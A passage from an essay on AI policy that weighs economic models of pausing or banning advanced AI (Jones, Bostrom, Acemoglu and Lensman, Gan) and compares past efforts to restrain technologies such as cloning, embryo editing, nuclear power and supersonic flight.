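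The thresholds depend on how long the benefits last. If the technology would be useful for ten years instead of two, a ban beats deploying now only above 33 percent risk, because a ban gives up all ten years of benefits. The threshold for the one-year pause rises only to about 4.8 percent. The decades of lost growth that Pethokoukis describes would count heavily against a ban but much less against a short pause that settled whether the technology was dangerous.

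But it is optimistic to assume that waiting would settle the question for certain. If a test caught half of all dangerous technologies and never raised a false alarm, waiting for it in the original example would be worth 9.5 minus 7.25, or 2.25, less than the 5 from deploying now. The test would have to catch about 69 percent of dangerous technologies to justify the year's delay.

A larger possible loss lowers both thresholds. If the loss has no limit, as Conti suspects is true of AI, any risk above zero is too high, whether it is one in a billion or one in two.

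### Option value and the two ways of learning

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the theory of option value in a 1974 article about developing natural areas. They showed that a positive average return is not enough to justify an irreversible project, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, because going ahead removes the chance to use later information. In the worked example, the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9.5.

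Waiting has option value only if the decision is hard to reverse and time brings useful knowledge. Innovation-first conservatives dispute the second condition because they think people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down. The firm learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by letting time pass. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success.

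Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises or holds steady as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, so the regulator can set it without knowing what the firm knows. A firm that scales up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. If the firm stays below the cap, it is probably holding back because of something it has learned or expects to learn, and since the firm is less cautious than society, society gains from its restraint.

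The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They think policy action may still be some way off. Their result supports a form of regulation that neither Conti nor Thierer proposes, but it does not show that the government should impose it today.

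Governments can also preserve options by preparing. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns that acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may be useless. It recommends that governments start now to build the capacity to govern AI. A government that had already trained inspectors and learned to monitor data centers could pause development later if evidence of danger grew stronger.

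### Why a faster technology can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, each able to keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back. In one of their examples, secondary schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Conti makes the same complaint about the student essay.

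Their rule for when a sector should switch uses these quantities:

- Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at yearly rates g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub>.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector.
- d is the yearly damage in the sector after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality.
- μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is.
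- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub> ÷ (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (d − α)Q<sub>N</sub> ÷ (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so μ falls and more sectors should switch, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage.

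Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They assume that half the adopting sectors would be trapped and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption is this slow because learning is slow, with 20 years without a disaster reducing the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

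In the model, people should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, but only if its damages would exceed its output. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the loss from being trapped. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay matter little. This counts against the common inference that a country should adopt AI faster the more promising it is. If damages would be smaller than output, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

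Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not support a permanent ban, because every sector eventually adopts the new technology if no disaster occurs. Private firms still adopt too early, since they ignore some of the damage they do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ by sector or, if that is too difficult, with a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Oakeshott's preference for slow change is closer to this approach than Conti's argument for suppression is.

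Acemoglu and Lensman's most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. They chose it for simplicity and say that early adoption might teach people more. If Hayek's followers are right about how people learn, people would learn little from decades of waiting, and a government would do better to allow trials in sectors where mistakes do little harm.

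Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing lines of research and finds that liability after harm occurs often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. The best policy in his model depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. The finding about liability supports Carroll's strict liability, at least for harms small enough for a company to pay for.

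### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones drops that assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where he asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth.

In Jones's first model, running advanced AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain, g, exceeds the expected loss, δ × v. If δ is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent and people should start running AI, but if δ is 2 percent,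 the loss is 12 percent and they should never start. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

If people do start running the AI, v rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. With δ at 1 percent and γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

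Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI delivers if all goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The first two rows make Conti's point about contented people more precise. If more wealth adds little to a life that is already good, even unlimited wealth does not justify a 10 percent risk of extinction. Jones adds that people with low incomes would be more willing to take that risk. This is similar to Oakeshott's view that the conservative disposition is weak where the present offers little to enjoy.

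Innovation-first conservatives have a better argument in the last row than in growth. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, so a society might accept a risk of more than one in four to double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But the figure in this row rests on the assumption that people must run the risk to get the medicine, which would not be true if Miller's specialized systems could produce the same cures.

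The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and building that view into the model would lower the acceptable risks. Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work by adding pauses to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported that an error in the code had hidden cases in which some pause was best.

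In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. He assumes that the risk over the next decade is 1 percent and that spending could remove at most half of it. If spending an entire year's income on safety would eliminate half of that removable part, he calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its income on safety every year.

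The best level of spending depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, it averaged 8.1 percent of national income but was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only benefits to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. A conservative who thinks Miller's estimate of extinction risk is wildly exaggerated could still accept this argument, which supports paying for safety research rather than banning AI.

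### Bostrom's case for arriving soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives furthest. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease considering dangerous surgery, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and he rejects Miller's comparison with Russian roulette. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

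That figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Bostrom starts with the choice between launching now and never launching, then moves to models in which safety research lowers the risk over time. In those models, waiting is worthwhile as long as the lower risk saves more expected life than people lose by dying in the meantime.

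*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent and more than nine years when it is 50 percent, if research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. If research doesn't reduce the risk, it is best to launch immediately, unless the risk is high enough to justify never launching. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, never launching becomes the best choice if future years are discounted by 3 percent.

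In many cases, Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. This would give accelerationists most of what they want until the last step, when developers would have to stop just as their investment was about to pay off. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests they might not stop, because it finds that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept larger gambles than are best for humanity.

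Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the loss of later generations for future work. Burke thought of society as a partnership that includes the unborn, so a follower of his could not accept this as a complete account. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label does not quite fit, because the paper often recommends a pause, and Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves imply any policy.

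He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early could discredit a later, more necessary one. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban, which would eliminate the option the pause was meant to preserve.

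### Can safety research make a pause worthwhile?

A pause may help even if people learn nothing from it, as long as researchers use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator could promise to limit both the danger and the delay. The limit on delay represents the lead over a rival state. Gan takes his numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, humans have a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of development at full speed.

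The regulator in this scenario wants to keep the risk to roughly 1 percent a month. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months even if a company used all its computing power for safety. The regulator can allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months of development. It can keep to both the risk limit and the delay limit only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

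One policy that keeps both promises is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. Since computing power keeps growing, the company can later match its old pace with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. That is a large reduction for a modest loss, but 8 percent is still more risk than is worth accepting for growth alone in Jones's model when γ is 2 or more.

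Gan also separates the danger of running a powerful model from the danger of creating a stronger one. Slower development does not by itself reduce the second danger, and it adds months of exposure to the first. A pause without productive safety research could therefore leave people worse off even if no rival existed. The distinction also matters for Bostrom's strategy of racing to AGI and pausing before release, which protects people only if the system is not dangerous while its developers build and test it.

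### Precaution when the loss is ruin

All these models weigh probabilities, which the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his colleagues think is a mistake for some dangers. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014) argues that when an action is suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

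Taleb and colleagues base their reasoning on the mathematics of ruin. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, even if the bets are favorable on average. Small risks of ruin also accumulate. A society that accepts a 1 percent chance of destruction every year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to harm that could spread everywhere. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, whose damage they consider more contained and better understood. By that standard, the principle would cover superintelligence if it could escape human control, but not a chatbot that writes a student's essay.

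The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids every option, including regulation, because regulation also creates risks. Banning genetically modified crops, for example, could cause hunger that the crops would have prevented. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

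Taleb limits his principle to risks of ruin, which answers part of this objection. Delaying a cure lets people die, but it does not end humanity, so the principle can forbid superintelligence without forbidding the delay. This answer fails if delay also risks ruin, as Bostrom believes it does, because superintelligence might help prevent engineered pandemics or a world war. The principle would then forbid both building superintelligence and not building it, and people would have to compare the probabilities after all.

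Few new technologies could meet a standard of near-certainty, either. People have eaten genetically modified crops for about three decades without a global disaster, yet a strict follower of the principle could reply that ruin needs to happen only once. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule, under which governments take special precautions against catastrophe but must consider what those precautions cost and what new dangers they create. Thierer makes a similar exception for catastrophic threats, but only when the harm is highly probable.

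### Which inputs decide the answer

Some of the inputs are value judgments that no experiment can settle, such as how much extra wealth matters to people who are already comfortable, how heavily to discount the future, and whether to count the unborn. Conservatives disagree among themselves about these judgments, and changing one can turn a recommendation to launch into a recommendation to stop.

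The probability of catastrophe is a matter of fact, but nobody knows it. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in his 2025 paper, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both figures are above 4.9 percent, the maximum acceptable risk in his earlier model when γ is 2 and AI brings rapid growth. They are far below the 29 percent maximum if AI also halves the death rate. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, so even a very large survey would not measure the actual probability.

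The choice between a pause and a permanent ban depends largely on what happens during the delay. If time brings reliable tests or better safety methods, a pause is usually the better choice. A ban becomes more attractive if the danger is high and waiting will neither reveal nor reduce it. For superintelligence, no one has measured how quickly a delay would reveal the danger or how much a year of research would improve safety. Governments could learn something about both by funding the research and checking whether tests on today's models predict the failures of the next ones.

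## What happened when societies held back a technology

The models do not settle how well a real government would carry out a pause or a ban. Past attempts to hold back technologies give some evidence on whether suppression is possible and whether it does more good than harm.

People on each side of the AI debate choose the cases that suit them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccine research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban on superintelligence, similarly cite nuclear power and drug approval in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They leave out failed attempts, such as the American government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption software in the 1990s.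 Programmers spread the code abroad anyway, and officials dropped most of the controls in 2000. Innovation-first writers tend to leave out leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, both of which governments phased out at a modest cost.

In some of the advocates' own examples, holding back a technology also did harm. Grace notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might not have worked, but the ban stopped researchers from finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares think the FDA kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. These cases support the advocates' claim that governments can stop a technology, but they also show that governments may stop the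 wrong one.

### Cloning and Leon Kass's council

The closest precedent for Conti's proposal is the conservative campaign against human cloning. It began in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. To clone an animal this way, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and make the egg start dividing. A cloned human embryo could in principle grow into a baby with the same genes as the donor of the body cell. Or scientists could take the embryo apart to obtain stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue.

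Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, gave opponents their best-known argument in a 1997 essay, "The Wisdom of Repugnance." He thought revulsion at cloning could express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. Conti's example of the grandmother's letters appeals to a similar reaction. But revulsion can fade. Many people, including Kass, objected to in vitro fertilization (IVF) when it was new, and by 2023 it accounted for 2.6 percent of American births.

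In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed Kass to chair the new President's Council on Bioethics. In its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), all 17 members who took a position opposed cloning to produce children and asked Congress to ban it. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reported that an eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position. The 17 disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The first choice of seven members was to allow it under regulation, while seven preferred a ban and three a moratorium. The seven who preferred a ban then settled for a four-year moratorium, which won by 10 votes to 7.

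The majority defended the moratorium with an argument much like the one from option value. Scientists could use the four years to learn from animal experiments whether they needed cloned embryos, and to look for alternatives. Researchers would also have a reason to help write good regulations, because they could not start work until the rules were in place. The minority thought people would learn mainly by trying, as Hayek's followers think about technology in general. They believed that no number of animal experiments could show scientists what they needed to know about human disease.

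The President's Council on Bioethics also limited the case for restraint. Its members wanted decision-makers to be persuaded before cloning went ahead, but said nobody should block it "simply out of some vague fear of possible future harms of unknown magnitude." They would interfere only to prevent harms that were serious, likely and important to the common good. Conti's claim that AI's downsides are "unfathomable" would not meet that standard by itself, although his more specific complaints about chatbots might.

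Few on the right were fully satisfied. Bush had wanted a permanent ban on all human cloning, and Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that the council had disappointed some conservatives. The libertarian magazine Reason accused the council of "reckless conservatism" in *Split Decision*.

Congress enacted neither the ban nor the moratorium. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the House voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to outlaw creating any cloned human embryo, and passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected, by 213 votes to 204, a Democratic bill that would have outlawed only implanting a cloned embryo in a womb. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but Republicans generally would not accept a law that left research on cloned embryos legal, and Democrats generally would not accept one that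 stopped it.

Opponents of AI could fail in the same way. If those who want to stop superintelligence or those who want to stop chatbots insist on a law that covers both, they may end up with no law at all. They would also face a similar drafting problem. American cloning bills usually named one laboratory technique, which made the offense clear but left other methods legal. Canada outlawed creating a human clone "by using any technique." An AI law that defines the offense by computing power is like the American bills, and one that defines it by an ability, such as outperforming humans, is closer to the Canadian law.

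By the mid-2010s, seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only cloning to produce children. More than half the states had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where scientists first cloned human embryos successfully in 2013. Even so, no one has shown that they produced a cloned baby. The FDA had told research institutions in 1998 that anyone who wanted to try would need its permission, which it would refuse. Disgust and the danger to the child probably deterred people at least as much. This supports Miller's hope that stigma can suppress a technology, but far more people want to use AI than ever wanted a clone.

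### Who pays for stem cell research

The rules on embryonic stem cells were much weaker than a ban because they covered only federal money. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to its spending bills. It forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on stem cells from embryos that scientists had already destroyed, but not from embryos destroyed after that date. He vetoed both bills that Congress passed to overturn this policy. President Barack Obama replaced the policy in March 2009.

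Companies, charities and states could still fund whatever research they liked. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research, including research with cloned embryos. The Bush policy therefore moved some research out of the federal system and probably slowed it, but did not suppress it. The policy's moral purpose was also narrower than a ban's. Taxpayers who believed the research killed human beings did not have to pay for the destruction of more embryos.

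Supporters of the policy felt vindicated in 2007, when scientists in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. American funding rules did not apply to Shinya Yamanaka, who led the Japanese team, so the policy deserves little credit for his discovery. Embryonic cells remained useful. In a trial published in 2025, 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from them. Nobody knows how much sooner such treatments would have arrived under a more generous policy.

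A similar limit on public funding would do little to slow AI, because private investors pay for most of it. It could still keep taxpayers from paying for AI they object to, such as companion chatbots in public schools.

### A spending rule that works as a ban

Conservatives had their greatest success in holding back a technology with gene editing. Crispr lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen point and rewrite it. If they edit an embryo, the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Since fiscal year 2016, at the urging of Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that bars the FDA from spending money to consider any proposed study that would make heritable genetic changes to a human embryo.

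This is formally a limit on spending, but it also binds private companies, because they need the FDA's permission to test such a treatment on people and the agency cannot accept the application. Nobody in the United States can therefore legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

| Rule | What it restricted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Dickey-Wicker Amendment, since 1996 | Research that creates or destroys human embryos | Limits federal funding only |
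| Bush stem cell policy, 2001–2009 | Research on newly obtained embryonic stem cells | Limited federal funding only |
| House cloning bill, 2001 and 2003 | All human cloning | Never became law |
| State cloning laws | All human cloning, or only cloning to produce children | Bind private researchers in 17 states |
| Aderholt rider, since fiscal 2016 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Limits FDA spending, but works as a national ban |

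The rider has survived under both parties. In 2019, when Democrats controlled the House, they left it out of a draft bill, then restored it by voice vote less than two weeks later. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) recounts the debate. Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat who carries a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer, hoped that research might one day remove it from her family. Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican whose daughter was born with heart defects, warned against leaving such decisions to "maverick bioengineers." The rider was still in the spending bill that the House passed on June 4, 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026).

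Nita Lowey, the Democrat who led the committee, disliked the rider because it denied every application regardless of merit. That is its main attraction for someone who distrusts regulators. But the rider works only because the FDA already had the power to forbid unapproved trials. No federal agency has a general power to license AI models, so before Congress could stop AI development by cutting off an agency's money, it would have to create the kind of regulator that Conti distrusts.

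Holding back embryo editing has done little medical harm in the United States so far. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 genetic disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. Most couples at risk can instead use IVF and choose an embryo without the disorder. Editing is also still unsafe, because it may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo.

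Meanwhile, gene editing for patients has flourished. When the rider first passed, David Prentice of the pro-life Charlotte Lozier Institute predicted in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* that it would not hinder treatments for people already born. The FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. This is good evidence that a government can forbid one use of a technology without stopping the rest, at least when a clear physical act, such as starting a pregnancy, separates the forbidden use from the others.

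Private owners also helped restrict gene editing. The Broad Institute, a research center that licenses newer forms of Crispr, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in humans. An AI developer or chipmaker could write similar terms into its contracts without a regulator's help, but they would bind only its own customers.

The American rule could not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. But commercial pressure is growing. Preventive, an American startup, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. In September 2026, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* reported that another American startup, Origin Genomics, was trying to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh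 the risks. In Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*, the FDA official Peter Marks said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice.

Some supporters of embryo editing hope to produce smarter or stronger children, which would be worth far more money than preventing a few rare diseases. If that becomes possible, it will be the first hard test of the rider. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that parents might then edit their children reluctantly, to keep up with others. Conti makes nearly the same argument about smartphones and AI. Hurlbut also thinks the rider has allowed time for a public debate that has barely advanced in ten years, so a pause does not guarantee that people will use it.

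### Nuclear power and the deaths nobody counted

Nuclear power is the innovation side's strongest example. The United States never banned it and still operates more reactors than any other country, but regulators kept adding safety requirements during the 1970s, and added more after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Environmental groups and local opponents also fought plants in court. Costs and construction times rose, and regulators approved no new reactor projects between 1978 and 2012. Higher interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed, and had led utilities to start canceling reactors before the accident.

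In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent site for spent fuel from commercial reactors. The condition for ending the pause was reasonable, but it depended on other people, who never met it. A pause on AI "until it is safe" could last as long for the same reason.

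To estimate the harm, researchers take the amount of nuclear electricity lost or gained, assume that coal and gas plants would make up the difference, and multiply by the deaths that air pollution from those plants causes per unit of electricity.

The most careful estimate concerns Germany, which decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to predict how each would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen used a simpler worldwide calculation in 2013 and estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths since 1971.

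Peter Lang made a much larger estimate in 2017 of what the world lost when nuclear power stalled. He assumed that costs would have kept falling, and construction would have kept growing, as quickly as before the slowdown. In his highest scenario, nuclear plants would have replaced 186,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal and gas by 2015 and prevented 9.5 million deaths, or about 51 per terawatt-hour. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. The number of deaths per terawatt-hour is fairly well supported, but few industries keep up their early rates of improvement for 40 years, so Lang's total is better read as an upper limit than as a measurement of the harm regulation caused.

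Even the German figure is large enough to show that caution can cause deaths that no one notices. Holding back nuclear power did much more harm than holding back embryo editing, partly because people who lost nuclear power burned coal, while people who could not edit embryos could usually screen them. The harm from suppressing AI would likewise depend on what people used in its place. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Miller, would still allow specialized medical systems, which would reduce the harm if those systems proved nearly as good as more general ones.

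### The ban on overland supersonic flight

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Aircraft at that speed produce a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had tested whether the public would tolerate the noise by flying aircraft that produced several booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with it. Environmental groups and ordinary residents supported the ban, which lasted more than half a century.

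The ban closed the American domestic market to supersonic airliners. The Anglo-French Concorde flew across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and sold few tickets at its high fares, so supersonic travel might have remained a luxury even without the ban. Nobody has a good estimate of what travelers lost. Critics argue more convincingly that the FAA gave manufacturers little reason to develop a quieter aircraft, because it limited speed when the harm came from noise.

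In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise standard. The reversal shows that a government can undo a long suppression once the original objection weakens, although companies had lost decades in which they might have solved the problem. For AI, this supports rules aimed at a specific harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, when someone can define and measure that harm. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because no one can safely measure the harm of losing control.

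### Biological weapons and Soviet cheating

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. No treaty yet required this. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable on a battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that if the United States developed them, poorer countries could copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Army destroyed its stocks within a few years, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning the weapons.

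The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

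Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still looks sound. The United States lost little of military value, kept its nuclear deterrent and helped to create a taboo that most governments respect. But superintelligence might give its owner a large advantage, so a rival's secret program could do more damage than the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program did. It therefore matters how well the United States could verify a deal with China. Inspectors would have an easier task in one respect, because training a frontier model takes far more equipment and power than growing anthrax.

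### Limits without suppression

The three federal laws that Yingling cited did not remove any technology from the market, and their results are mixed.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 relies on parental consent. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had broken it. But the law applies only to services aimed at children or to companies that know a user is a child, and children can lie about their age. Legislators who want to keep minors away from companion chatbots will have the same problem.

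The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which does not cover life or disability insurance, took 13 years to get through Congress, although the House passed it by 414 votes to 1. That delay supports Conti's fear that legislators will act too slowly on AI, even when almost nobody opposes a rule.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended government review of foreign investment from mainly takeovers to some purchases of small stakes. Yingling argued in Compact that it did so "without enfeebling the entire sector." The boom in American AI companies since then supports his claim, but it does not show how much sensitive technology the law protected.

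### How AI differs from these cases

Four features of a technology help explain why some of these limits held: how much money people could make from it, how easily officials could see it, how many people or organizations could develop it, and how easily others could copy it.

| Technology | Commercial value | Visibility | Who can develop it | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned or edited babies | Small so far | Low in the laboratory | Many laboratories and clinics | Moderate; needs skilled staff |
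| Nuclear power | Large | High | Few companies and states | Low; each plant costs billions |
| Supersonic airliners | Uncertain | Very high | Few manufacturers | Low |
| Biological weapons | None | Very low | Many governments | High for those with the skills |
| Frontier AI in training | Very large | High for buildings, low for their use | Few companies | Low before training is finished |
| Chatbots already released | Very large | Low | Millions can run or adapt them | Very high for downloadable models |

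AI's commercial value is the greatest obstacle to suppression. Cloning had no large industry behind it, and when Nixon gave up biological weapons, his generals had better ones. Nuclear power had great value, but buyers could get the same electricity from coal, often for less. Companies expect AI to do work they now pay people to do, and many voters already use it. A government that banned it would have to resist far more pressure than Congress has faced over edited embryos.

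The small number of frontier AI developers makes a halt easier. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists around the world complied, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Far fewer people head the companies that train the largest AI models, but they are commercial rivals, which most of the biologists were not.

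Governments have usually found it easier to prevent an invention than to take it back after it has spread. Superintelligence differs from the chatbots that Conti wants to keep out of civil society because it does not yet exist to be copied. A developer must first train a frontier model in a large data center, but once a company publishes the finished model, copies can spread within hours. The encryption controls of the 1990s failed for much the same reason, and developers did not need a data center to write encryption software.

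## Whether the United States can slow down while China does not

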